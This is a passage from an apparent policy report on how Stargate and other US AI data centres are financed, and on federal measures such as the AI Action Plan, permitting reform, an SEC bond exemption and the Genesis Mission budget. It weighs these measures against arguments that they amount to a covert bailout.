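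## Stargate, announced at the White House and paid for privately

Two months after the USCC asked Congress for a Manhattan Project for AGI, President Trump announced an AI project of similar size that needed nothing from Congress. On 21 January 2025, his first full day back in office, he presented Stargate, a new company that planned to spend $500 billion over four years on data centres for OpenAI. Companies and their lenders were to supply the money. The plan came to $125 billion a year, slightly more than the Manhattan Project's peak annual spending by Aschenbrenner's conversion.

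### The announcement

OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) names four initial shareholders: OpenAI, Oracle, the Japanese investment company SoftBank, and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX. SoftBank took responsibility for the finances and OpenAI for operations, and SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, became chairman. The technology partners were Arm, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and OpenAI. The company would "begin deploying $100 billion immediately". According to press reports that week, SoftBank and OpenAI would each put in $19 billion for 40 percent of the company, and Oracle and MGX would put in less. Other investors and lenders would have to provide the rest.

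OpenAI and SoftBank also wrote that Stargate would help keep the United States and its allies secure, and called it "a strategic capability". The claim was not binding, and they named no military use or government customer. The same paragraph promised American leadership in AI and hundreds of thousands of jobs, so national security was one selling point among several.

MGX belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. Stargate therefore had public capital from the start, though it came from one of the Gulf states that invest in AI abroad, not from the United States.

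### What the president offered

Trump's offer was mostly about electricity. In the transcript published by the American Presidency Project, he called China a competitor, said he wanted the technology kept in the United States and promised to "help a lot through emergency declarations". Companies would be able to build power stations next to their data centres. He had declared a national energy emergency the day before. According to E&E News' *Trump 'energy emergency' centers on tech boom, national defense*, the order tied new electricity supply to national defence and gave the defence secretary 60 days to assess weaknesses in the country's fuel and power supply.

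Two days after the announcement, reporters asked Trump whether the companies had the money. "I don't know if they do," he answered, then added that "the government's not putting up anything" (Judd, *Trump shrugs off Elon Musk's criticism of AI announcement*). No federal grant, loan or guarantee for Stargate appears to have followed by early December 2026.

The first construction began before the announcement. Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison said at the event that ten data centres were already being built in Abilene, Texas, CNBC reported. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), a survey of the American sites, dates the start of work there to the second quarter of 2024, when Joe Biden was president.

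### The dispute over the money

Elon Musk, who was then advising Trump and owned OpenAI's rival xAI, wrote within hours that the partners "don't actually have the money" and that SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied, "Wrong, as you surely know," and invited Musk to visit the first site. The White House press secretary said that Americans should take the president's and the chief executives' word for it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *President Trump shrugs off Elon Musk's criticism of $500 billion Stargate plan*, attributed the quarrel to years of hostility between the two men. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time.

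Musk's motives do not determine whether he was right. The companies had not disclosed how they would contribute, but as Judd pointed out, they did not need to already have the cash, because they could borrow or bring in other investors. Scott Bade, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told GZERO Media that whether all $500 billion would eventually be invested was "another question".

Six months after the announcement, the joint venture had made no deals to build a data centre and had cut back its near-term goal, according to PYMNTS's *Stargate Dials Back Near-Term Goal Amid Disagreement Over Data Center Sites*. The technology writer M.G. Siegler thought that Stargate still existed only in name, and "just barely."

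Musk was therefore close to right about the new company. But the data centres went ahead because OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank financed them through separate contracts. The companies used the name Stargate for all of these projects. By September 2025, OpenAI put Stargate at nearly 7 gigawatts of planned capacity and more than $400 billion of investment over three years.

### How the data centres are financed

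Most of the sites depend on a chain of promises. OpenAI has agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle over five years, according to Scott's *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Moves To Silence Funding Doubts* (2026). Oracle buys the chips and signs long leases on unbuilt buildings. Developers then use those leases to borrow the cost of construction from banks. In New Mexico, for example, Oracle's commitment helped the developers borrow some $18 billion from about 20 banks in 2025, according to Peck's *The AI borrowing binge is back in the spotlight* (2026).

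No partner has published how much Stargate has raised or how much of that is debt, but the known financing suggests that most of it is. The New Mexico loans are entirely debt, and JPMorgan Chase lent at least $2.3 billion for Abilene. In November 2026 Oracle raised another $20 billion, about $10 billion in shares and $10 billion in debt (Faisal, 2026, *Oracle Says Its OpenAI Infrastructure Deal Is Fully Funded*). Oracle also relies on vendor financing, a form of borrowing in which suppliers let a customer pay later.

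Oracle has the lowest credit rating of the hyperscalers. In September its bonds due in 2055 traded at 77 cents on the dollar, and Peck reported that its shares had lost 30 percent since the start of the year. On 20 November, a minute after the stock market closed, Oracle posted that it had secured all the funding it needed for the OpenAI contract and that any contrary media reports would be "incorrect and wrong". It did not say which reports it meant (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). Oracle's shares rose by as much as 3.3 percent.

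If the statement is accurate, the private market financed one of the weakest of the large borrowers during the worst month of the sell-off, which is evidence that Stargate did not yet need a public rescue. But the statement covers only Oracle's side of the contract. Oracle does not expect to take in more cash than it spends until the second half of its 2028 financial year, and its plan depends on OpenAI paying. The contract averages $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI's annualised revenue in November. Payments will presumably start lower and rise as sites open, but OpenAI will need much higher sales, or a steady supply of new investors, to make them.

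### The sites in late 2026

Epoch AI's survey covers seven American sites with a combined planned capacity of more than 9 gigawatts, a little less than New York City's peak electricity demand. In April, Epoch AI estimated that the sites could power as much AI computing as the whole world had at the end of 2025. The capacities in the table are Epoch AI's.

| Site | Planned capacity | Latest known state |
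|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Nearly complete in November 2026, according to Oracle |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | Fully permitted; Oracle expected the handover of Nvidia's newest chips within weeks |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | Under construction, with payments in question |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | No power online in July 2026 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Foundation work in February 2026 |
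| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Foundation work in March 2026 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Land cleared by February 2026, but no large data centre visible |

Oracle says OpenAI trained its Astra-6 model at Abilene, so private money has already paid for frontier development there. But the finished part of Stargate is small compared with what was announced. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* projects a capital cost of $32.5 billion for Milam County, or about $27 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, all of Abilene would cost around $32 billion and the seven sites together around $250 billion, half the original target. OpenAI's figures from September 2025 imply more than twice as much per gigawatt. Neither figure measures actual spending, and the total spent, including on the unfinished sites, is not public.

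In March 2026 OpenAI and Oracle dropped a plan to enlarge Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts. DigiBanglaTech's *OpenAI, Oracle Drop Data Center Expansion Plan in Texas 'Stargate' Project* (2026), relaying reports by Reuters and Bloomberg, attributed the decision mainly to funding constraints and OpenAI's shifting demand forecasts. OpenAI's Sachin Katti, quoted in TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center*, said the company had chosen to put the capacity elsewhere. Within weeks another private company, Microsoft, filled the gap by taking on the adjacent 900-megawatt site, without needing federal help.

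The New Mexico site has run into more difficulty. Residents have fought the project since at least 2025, and in the summer of 2026 the state land commissioner rejected part of its plans. In September Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice, reserving the right to delay payments because of events outside its control. The notice does not cancel the lease, and Oracle says the project is on schedule. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* still projected completion in late 2028. But the price of insurance against an Oracle default rose on the day of the notice, and the extra interest that investors demanded on debt for other data centres leased to Oracle also rose briefly.

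### The Ohio campus

OpenAI's largest commitment since then is in Pike County, Ohio, where it signed a 20-year lease on about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity in August 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's announcement does not use the Stargate name, but SoftBank is again behind the project. Its subsidiary SB Energy will build and own the campus, partly on Energy Department land at a former uranium enrichment plant. Oladimeji (2026), in *OpenAI in Early Talks for 10GW Data Center Lease in Ohio*, put the full cost at up to $500 billion, as much as the whole of Stargate.

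OpenAI says it will pay for each part only once SB Energy has finished it, using revenue and capital raised from investors. Lenders have to commit their money years earlier, so Nvidia has provided a guarantee. If OpenAI becomes insolvent or misses its rent, SB Energy looks for another tenant or a buyer, and Nvidia generally pays the difference between what that brings in and a guaranteed minimum. Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* explains that Nvidia's payments are capped at $105 billion and cover the first 4.25 gigawatts, and that OpenAI must pay Nvidia back. Nvidia is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy.

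Like Broadcom's promise on Anthropic's chips, this guarantee depends on a supplier's credit. OpenAI is most likely to default when demand for AI has collapsed. Other tenants would then be scarce and Nvidia's chip sales would be falling too, so Nvidia would have to pay just when it could least afford to. A federal backstop would be less exposed to this risk.

Governments are more involved in Ohio than at the Texas sites, although the federal government still has no money in the data centre. The campus needs a gas-fired power plant costing about $33 billion, which Trump announced in February 2026 among the first projects under a $550 billion trade deal with Japan. Under the deal, Japan funds American projects in return for lower tariffs, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Trump Announces Largest-Ever U.S. Gas-Fired Plant Coming to Ohio* (2026). If the lower tariffs bring in less revenue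 than the old ones would have, the Treasury indirectly bears part of the cost, without an appropriation.

In June the campus also entered FAST-41, a federal programme that coordinates environmental reviews and publishes deadlines for them but waives no environmental law. County officials have proposed exempting the buildings from property tax for 15 years. In exchange, the schools, the county and other local bodies would receive $1.5 billion if all 17 buildings are built, according to a draft that Pike County (2026) published for comment in November.

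Much of this is still only planned. The first 800 megawatts should open in 2028, largely using existing power lines. SB Energy's affiliate is so far seeking approval for only about 2 of the 9.2 gigawatts of gas generation. Analysts interviewed in *A Massive, Trump-Backed Power Plant May Be Too Big to Succeed* (Gearino, 2026) saw more pitfalls than potential benefits in the plant.

### A government stamp, or a project too important to fail

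Stargate and the Ohio campus are not cases of state funding replacing private capital. OpenAI's customers and investors, Oracle's shareholders, banks and suppliers pay for nearly all of the computing, though Abu Dhabi is a shareholder in Stargate and Japan is behind the Ohio power plant. The money buys data centres and chips for one company's training runs and products. Ordinary commercial events trigger the payments, such as the completion of a building or, for any payment by Nvidia, missed rent. No payment depends on an official finding about China or national defence, and private backers had not abandoned the work when Trump endorsed it.

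The White House event can be read as an endorsement that helps companies raise private money. S&P Global's *SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX commit to $100B for Stargate AI infrastructure* (2025) described OpenAI as taking full advantage of the political publicity around the new administration. An investor might reasonably conclude that a project the president had praised would get its permits and face little hostile regulation.

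There is little evidence that the White House endorsement raised much money by itself. The joint venture made no data centre deals in its first six months, and lenders later priced Oracle's debt according to Oracle's finances. The endorsement also had little influence on local politics. A New Mexico official held up one site, and Lordstown banned future data centres. Days after the 2026 midterms, OpenAI promised to change how it builds data centres (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI announces data centre community compact after political earthquake*). Federal support seems to have helped most in Ohio, where it came with land, a place in the permitting queue and Japanese money.

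Others see Stargate as a first step towards a project too important to fail. A president has endorsed it, its backers call it a national-security asset, and dozens of banks now depend on OpenAI's rent. If the private money ran out, officials would face half-built campuses, one of them partly on federal land, and would already have an argument for paying. OpenAI's remarks about federal guarantees in November 2025 strengthened this view.

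But Trump has made no such commitment, and his answer about the partners' money ("They're very rich people, so I hope they do") left him free to blame them if it ran out. The security argument also fits the data centres better than the company renting them. Microsoft's move into Abilene suggests that a well-placed site can find another user as long as some large company still has cash. A government worried about computing capacity could let OpenAI or its lenders take the loss and help a new tenant move in. That would be much harder if every likely tenant ran short of money at the same time.

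## The AI Action Plan and help that needs no new spending

On 23 July 2025, six months after the Stargate event, the Trump administration published its plan to help the whole AI industry, *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025), under the heading "Winning the Race". In the opening statement, Trump calls it a national security imperative for the United States to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, described AI supremacy over China as the plan's foundation for American security. But the plan gives no overall budget and proposes no payments to the companies building frontier models.

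### What the plan pays for

Most of the spending the AI Action Plan recommends is on research. It calls for agencies to invest in automated laboratories, scientific datasets and new ways of making things like drones and robots, using powers they already have, including Title III of the Defense Production Act. It keeps the chip factory subsidies that Congress approved in 2022 but would drop conditions that have little to do with chips. It also supports the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that gives academics computing time. None of these measures would pay for a commercial laboratory's training run.

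The plan is more specific about rules. It recommends exempting common kinds of data centre work from full environmental review, opening federal land to data centres and their power plants, and putting more projects into FAST-41, the permitting programme that the Ohio campus later joined. It would also steer federal AI money away from states whose AI regulations the administration considers burdensome.

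One recommendation in the AI Action Plan touches on financing. Start-ups and universities often cannot afford the long contracts that hyperscalers require for large amounts of computing, so the plan urges the government to encourage something like a commodity market, where people could buy computing for immediate or later delivery. That would help small buyers, but somebody still has to finance a data centre before anyone can trade its output. The plan also recommends that the Pentagon sign agreements with cloud companies that give it priority access to their computing in a national emergency. These agreements are evidently meant for a crisis in which the government is short of computing and private companies have plenty.

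### The permitting order

*Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, the order Trump signed the same day, goes further on money. It covers data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, and much of what they depend on, such as power lines, gas turbines, nuclear equipment and chips. A project qualifies if its sponsor has committed at least $500 million, if it adds more than 100 megawatts of demand, if it protects national security, or if the secretary of defence, the interior, commerce or energy designates it. Any data centre the order covers therefore qualifies on size alone, without its sponsor having to make a security case.

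Trump's executive order on data center construction directs the commerce secretary to launch an initiative that "could include" grants, tax credits, loans, loan guarantees and offtake agreements, which are promises to buy what a project will produce. A president cannot appropriate money or create a tax break by order, so the order asks agencies to identify support they already have the power to give. BDC Network's *Trump executive order aimed at speeding up data center construction*, a report for the building trade, overstates this when it says the order offers grants, tax credits and loan guarantees.

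If private capital became scarce, a less noticed clause of the order could matter more. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires agencies to study the environmental effects of major federal actions, and paying for a project can count as one. The order presumes that federal aid doesn't count if it covers less than half of a project's cost. At Epoch AI's projected cost of about $27 billion per gigawatt, the government could put roughly $13 billion into a one-gigawatt site without that money triggering a review, provided an agency had that much to lend.

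It is hard to tell how much support has followed from the order, because an agency can use an older programme without mentioning it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, keeps a list of federal help in AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms*. The list, which cites documents from as late as February 2026, describes the order only as "proposing" financial support. The one loan on it is $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, whose electricity will go to Microsoft. The Energy Department made that loan in November 2025 under its existing lending powers. The owner, Constellation, had announced the restart and a 20-year contract with Microsoft more than a year earlier, so the loan made a project cheaper that private money was already supporting. (The Pentagon lends under separate powers.)

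The AI Now Institute also argues in *Reassert Congressional Authority over White House AI Executive Order Overreach* that Congress could use its control of spending to supervise whatever the Commerce Department sets up. The order contains almost every instrument a state would need to replace private capital, but no money of its own. Eligibility does not depend on private finance having failed.

### A looser rule for data centre bonds

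In August 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, made it easier to sell one kind of data centre debt. In a securitisation, a company pools income, such as rent from data centres, and sells bonds repaid from that income. After the 2008 crisis, in which banks had sold bonds backed by mortgages they knew to be bad, Congress required the sponsor of a securitisation to keep at least 5 percent of the risk.

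The SEC's staff agreed, in a letter to a law firm, that many data centre bonds fall outside this requirement. According to CFi.CN's *AI数据中心债监管意外松绑 401k投资风险悄然上升* (2026), a Chinese market report, the staff reasoned that car loans pay themselves off as borrowers make payments, whereas data centre bonds depend on how well a business does, including its rents, power costs and replacement of old equipment. Sponsors may also bet against their own bonds and need not show investors the results of their checks on the assets. *SEC Exempts Data-Center Bonds From Key Securitization Rules* (Bramwell, 2026) describes the exempt deals as a major subset of the market. But *Data centre securitisation* (Stan, 2026) notes that the letter has no legal force, so it does not bind a court.

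Lawyers told Stan that sponsors could now hold less equity in these deals, but the amount this frees is small. CFi.CN puts the whole market at a little over $60 billion. The 5 percent minimum that sponsors had to keep would be about $3 billion, less than half a percent of what four hyperscalers expected to spend in 2026. This assumes that every deal qualifies and every sponsor had kept exactly the minimum. Most data centre debt takes other forms. Asset-backed securities, the category these bonds had belonged to, made up 26.4 percent of the $105.3 billion of debt in EconoTimes' *S&P Global Ratings Dashboard Tracks $105.3 Billion in Data Center Debt Issuance* (2026).

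The exemption could have a larger effect by making deals quicker to arrange. In *SEC exemption clears path for more data-center asset-backed bonds*, Almazora (2026) thought it might accelerate a wave of new bonds, just as Nvidia and Wall Street firms were announcing a $500 billion financing push. That wave had not arrived by September, when AI debt issuance was far below its June level, though the fall might have been worse without the exemption. Letting sellers keep less of a bond also doesn't make others want to buy it, and some buyers may ask for more interest when the seller has less at stake.

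In early September, Hunter (2026) noted in *Data Centers Getting Easier to Finance, Harder to Build* that the SEC had helped data centre operators raise money while officials at another level of government were making it harder for them to build.

### The Affordability and Jobs Act

Congress took up the building problem with the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced on 30 September 2026. The Senate passed it by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November, the House passed it by 249 to 176 on 1 December, and Trump signed it two days later. According to CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump* (2026), 46 House Democrats voted for the bill and 165 against. Eleven House Republicans also voted against it. The main changes described below come from Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes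 Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026).

| Rule | Before | Under the act |
|---|---|---|
| Time to sue over a federal environmental review | Up to six years | 150 days |
| What a court can do about a flawed review | Cancel the approval or halt construction | Send the review back for correction while the project goes ahead |
| Who can sue | Anyone who claims injury | Only those who allege direct harm and raised the issue during public comment |
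| State refusal of a water-quality certificate | Possible on broad grounds | Requires clear and convincing evidence |
| Length of nationwide Clean Water Act permits | Five years | Ten years |

The administration presented the act mainly as a way to cut prices and create jobs. The White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026) begins with "faster permits, lower costs and more American jobs". Portuondo (2026), in *Trump signs permitting bill into law*, reported the administration's estimate that the act would unlock $1.5 trillion of energy investment, and Trump's forecast of the biggest infrastructure boom since the interstate highways. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democratic sponsor, supported it to get more renewable energy built, a goal Trump does not share.

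Supporters have good evidence that reviews and lawsuits cause long delays. The White House puts the average review of an energy project at 4.5 years. Resources for the Future, a research institute, found that opponents challenged nearly a third of the solar projects and half of the wind projects that had completed a full environmental study. The challenged projects took 53 months to reach operation, compared with 38 for the rest. The Breakthrough Institute, which favours faster building, examined 387 appeals court cases from 2013 to 2022. Agencies won 71 percent of the challenges to energy projects, but the litigation delayed those projects by an average of 3.9 years. Supporters conclude that lawsuits mostly hold up lawful projects, and that investors have to charge for the risk.

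But agencies lost almost three in ten of those cases, and under the new law a builder could finish a project before the agency has corrected its review. House Democratic leaders said the act "guts the National Environmental Policy Act" and does not guarantee that the administration will approve low-carbon energy. AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) called the act a "backdoor bailout" of the AI industry and objected that it takes away the few powers that states, towns and tribes have over large technology companies, in return for token protection for electricity customers.

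The act probably does less for data centres than for their power supply. NEPA applies when a federal agency acts, for example by leasing land or issuing a permit. Many data centres are on private land and mostly need state or local approval, as the disputes in New Mexico and Lordstown showed. A gas pipeline or a long transmission line is much more likely to need federal approval.

### Overt and covert bailouts

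Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) made the bailout argument most fully in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, published in The Nation a week before the House vote. They conceded that the bill pledges no public money to AI companies, and relied on a distinction that law professor Cheryl Block drew after the savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s.

*Overt and Covert Bailouts* (Block, 1992) defines a bailout as government help intended to keep a financially distressed business or industry from failing. An overt bailout is a direct payment, a loan or a guarantee. A covert one works through tax breaks, relief from regulation or protection from competition. In 1981, for example, Congress gave steelmakers extra time to meet clean air standards because the industry was in distress. Two years later, the Reagan administration raised tariffs on imported motorcycles with engines over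 700 cubic centimetres, when Harley-Davidson was the only American company making engines of that size. Block thinks covert bailouts deserve as much scrutiny as overt ones. In *Measuring the True Cost of Government Bailout* (2010), she called for the federal budget to count their cost, and expected them to continue even if Congress abolished overt ones. An administration that has ruled out a federal bailout of AI could therefore still provide a covert one.

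Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer see the permitting act as part of a series that includes the SEC letter and a November White House request that agencies limit liability for cybersecurity incidents. They also cite the act's timing, as Congress was hurrying to pass it while investors were selling AI stocks and before a new Democratic majority arrived in January.

The act does not fit Block's definition of a bailout well. She distinguishes bailouts from incentive subsidies, which encourage an activity and are often available regardless of a company's finances. The new rules apply equally to wind farms, pipelines and the richest hyperscaler. Block considers a firm distressed when it probably cannot meet its obligations in the near future, which might describe some neoclouds in November but not Microsoft. The sponsors had negotiated for years and introduced the bill six days before the Nasdaq's October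 record, so they almost certainly did not design it to stop the later crash. The sell-off may have helped speed its passage, and Block does count some laws with another stated purpose as bailouts, such as a 1970 law that let newspapers cooperate in ways antitrust law would otherwise forbid. Congress justified that law as protecting an independent press, but it was explicitly for newspapers in economic distress.

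The request to limit liability has a closer precedent in Block's article. In 1957 Congress capped what nuclear companies would have to pay after an accident, because they had said they would not build reactors otherwise. Block calls this a prospective bailout, granted before any firm is in trouble. A cap on damages from AI-assisted hacking would similarly leave part of the loss with the victims.

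### Cheaper capital or replacement capital

A faster permit can be worth a great deal to a company that already has funds. If a finished one-gigawatt data centre costing $27 billion stood idle for a year waiting for a power line, interest at the 8.5 percent that Anthropic's least protected lenders wanted would come to about $2.3 billion. Avoiding the delay would save that money, but it would not help a developer that cannot borrow the $27 billion. Faster permits may even widen a financing gap for a while, because projects that get them sooner need their construction money sooner. The act could also increase the amount of capital that companies need. *The AI Bailout begins with BAAJA* (Raskin, 2026) notes that it makes data centre companies pay for the electricity they take from the grid, which gives them a reason to build their own gas plants.

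Looser rules can bring back private money if the old rules had kept it away. But this law only partly addresses the local opposition that worried investors in November. Investors who saw the act as a bailout would have had some reason to buy technology shares. Those shares instead fell sharply six days after the Senate vote and again the day after Trump signed the act, although share prices move for many reasons.

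Raskin, a former governor of the Federal Reserve, calls the act the first, regulatory phase of a bailout and expects a second phase of public money. In 1980 and 1982 Congress loosened the rules on failing savings-and-loan institutions in the hope that they would recover. They took bigger risks instead, and the eventual rescue cost taxpayers more than $120 billion. The comparison is imperfect because the government had insured the depositors of those institutions and so had to pay when they failed, but it has made no such promise to the holders of data centre bonds. According to CFi.CN, many of those bonds are now in funds that Americans hold in their workplace retirement accounts. If the SEC's exemption puts more of them there, a future government could find it politically harder to let the bonds default, even without a legal duty to pay.

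## The Genesis Mission and its budget

The permitting order of July 2025 listed many ways to support AI but provided no money. On 24 November 2025, Trump signed an order that launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to speed up scientific research, and put the government's own scientists and supercomputers to work on AI. In the order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump describes a race for dominance in AI and calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The USCC had used the same comparison a year earlier for a project to reach AGI, but the Genesis order does not mention AGI.

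The comparison to the Manhattan Project fits the Energy Department's history better than its budget. The department and its 17 national laboratories grew out of that project, which could spend almost without limit. The Genesis order makes its tasks depend on available appropriations in seven places, though such conditions are standard in executive orders.

### What the order set up

The order created the American Science and Security Platform, a system to connect the department's supercomputers, cloud computing, scientific data, AI models and automated laboratories. Researchers would use government data from decades of experiments to train models for specific fields such as chemistry or fusion physics. A model might then propose a new alloy, a simulation would check it, a robotic laboratory would make and measure a sample, and the result would go back into the training data. The aim is to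 double the productivity of American research within a decade.

The energy secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to try to demonstrate the platform on one of them. The department chose 26 challenges, including faster delivery of fusion energy and better forecasts of the water available for energy production, according to IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*. The department had unveiled the platform by the mission's first anniversary, as Wilkinson (2026) reported in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*.

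Some of the work is military. In July 2026 the White House published a separate list of 18 challenges for agencies across the government. They include using AI to speed up the design, testing and certification of parts for conventional and nuclear weapons, and to trace nuclear material to its source. These are security reasons to use AI in government laboratories, but they do not require the government to keep any particular AI company in business.

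### The first awards

The American Institute of Physics noted at the time that the order committed no funding. The department had to start with existing funds. Some came from the tax law of July 2025, which included $150 million for preparing the department's scientific data and building AI models with it. Brian Babin, who chairs the House Science Committee, credited that law with helping to start the mission.

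In December 2025 the department announced more than $320 million in awards. According to insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025), the money came from the tax law and other Energy Department appropriations. The tax law must therefore have supplied less than half of it. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, argues that the department relabelled existing research spending as Genesis. The awards he lists include $79 million for SciDAC, a scientific computing programme that began in 2001, and $16 million for DIII-D, a fusion experiment that has run since the 1980s. His criticism is weaker for two other items, $40 million for a cloud system to share data and models between laboratories and $30 million for a group developing scientific AI models. Both do what the order asked for, even if planning for them began earlier.

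A $293 million call for proposals followed on 17 March 2026. Teams from national laboratories, companies and universities could apply for $500,000 to $750,000 for a nine-month trial, or $6 million to $15 million over three years, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission* (2026). Lockwood understands that the department took this money from the research budgets of its own programme offices and made those offices compete to get it back. Applicants in effect had to include a company that would sign a binding commitment.

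Darío Gil, the under secretary for science who directs the mission, has disputed reports that it diverts research funds (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The disagreement is partly about what counts as diverting funds. An official who moves money from ordinary fusion research to fusion research with AI can say that the money still pays for fusion, but a physicist whose project does not use AI has less funding to apply for.

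The Department of Energy chose 278 projects in July. One, on AI and nuclear energy, received $60 million, about a fifth of the total. In October the department added $159 million for larger projects and $96 million for early-career researchers (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*). The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists 12 new larger projects, which works out at about $13 million each, and gives a first-year total of 297 projects. By then the department was calling the subject "Super Intelligence (SI) for science".

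### The $1.2 billion request

The administration asked for much more in April 2026, in its budget request for fiscal year 2027, which began that October. It wanted $1.2 billion for the Office of AI and Quantum, a new part of the Energy Department that would coordinate Genesis. According to *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Zhang, 2026), the money would pay to run new AI supercomputers, upgrade the laboratories that house them and support work on quantum computers. Congress had already approved the $1.2 billion in 2021 for hydrogen hubs, regional centres for producing and using hydrogen fuel, so the request would have moved public money from hydrogen to AI without adding to the total.

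In the same budget, the administration proposed cutting the Office of Science, the country's largest funder of the physical sciences, by 13 percent. DOE Office of Science's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* puts the request at $7.14 billion, down from $8.24 billion. Biological and environmental research would lose 54 percent and basic energy sciences 20 percent. Even the office's advanced computing programme would lose 1 percent, though it would spend more of its remaining budget on AI.

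The AI request and the science cut almost cancel out. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* puts the request for all the offices under Gil at $8.38 billion, compared with $8.26 billion the year before. Soon after the order, Adrian Cho reported in Science that researchers worried the new office would grow at the Office of Science's expense. "We can't abandon the rest of science," one observer warned. Because of the hydrogen money, this isn't a direct transfer from science to AI, but the result for a chemist or a climate scientist would be much the same.

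Ramzanali, who opposes bailing out AI companies, welcomed the March call for proposals but worried about cuts elsewhere. Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* compared the call with a request to cut the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research at universities, from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion. That cut would be about 16 times as large as the Genesis call.

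Congress wanted to support the mission through existing offices. The House Appropriations Committee proposed $8.525 billion for the Office of Science, with more for AI and Genesis, but the House bill gave no money to the separate AI and quantum office. The committee also asked for more detail on the mission's costs and infrastructure needs, according to the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026). IFP, a think tank that supports the mission, similarly argued that Congress should first insist on concrete goals and then fund them.

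The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published its draft on 12 November, during the sell-off in technology shares. Wilkinson reported that the draft recommended a ceiling of about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three Energy Department offices, and that both chambers had rejected the $1.2 billion. As of 23 November there was no final appropriation for 2027, and the department was operating at 2026 levels under a stopgap law that expires on 11 December. Such laws usually bar agencies from starting new programmes, so the delay also constrains the mission. Gil told Wilkinson that the mission was "limited by funding at the scale of the impact we ought to be having".

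These decisions are some of the best available evidence of what Congress will fund when a president invokes both the Manhattan Project and a race for AI. Members of both chambers liked the mission but were willing to give it hundreds of millions of dollars, not billions. However, they were deciding how much to spend on scientific research, at a time when private AI developers could still raise money. Congress might be more or less generous if asked to keep a leading AI laboratory running.

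### How much of the $5 billion was new

The largest funding figure for Genesis came in July 2026, when the White House announced "more than $5 billion in Federal commitments" from more than 15 agencies. Its announcement, *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), gives no breakdown and does not call the money new. Officials named some contributions at a summit that week, according to AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026). The table assumes that all of these contributions count towards the $5 billion.

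| Contributor | Amount | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Department | More than $250 million | Its existing budget, for the research awards |
| Pentagon, fiscal 2026 | More than $200 million | Its budget for the year then under way |
| Pentagon, fiscal 2027 | More than $1.3 billion | A budget that Congress had not yet passed |
| NASA | More than $100 million over several years | Its administrator's estimate |
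| Everyone else | About $3 billion | No published breakdown |

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the House Science Committee that the $5 billion would come from the NSF, NASA and other agencies. He also said that total federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Most of the sum is therefore likely to be existing or already planned spending under a new name. The agencies also promised datasets and research facilities, so some of it might be the value of things the government already owns.

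None of the $5 billion can be identified as new money. The first two rows, about $450 million, clearly came from existing budgets. The Pentagon's $1.3 billion could be new if Congress increases the defence research budget to pay for it, but the Pentagon might equally count AI, quantum and biotechnology projects it would have funded anyway. Nobody outside the government can check the remaining $3 billion without a list.

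Relabelling can still change what scientists do. If an agency makes grants conditional on using AI, researchers will use more of it, and some of the money will reach companies that sell computing. But that money comes from other research, and a government that tried to fill a financing gap this way would soon run out of research funds to redirect.

### Who pays for the supercomputers

In October 2025, a month before the order, the Energy Department announced partnerships with AMD, Nvidia and Oracle to put AI supercomputers in its laboratories. AMD and Nvidia make the chips, and Oracle's cloud business supplies two of the three main systems.

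- Lux, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, has about 10,000 AMD chips and comes from Oracle.
- Equinox, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, has about 10,000 Nvidia chips.
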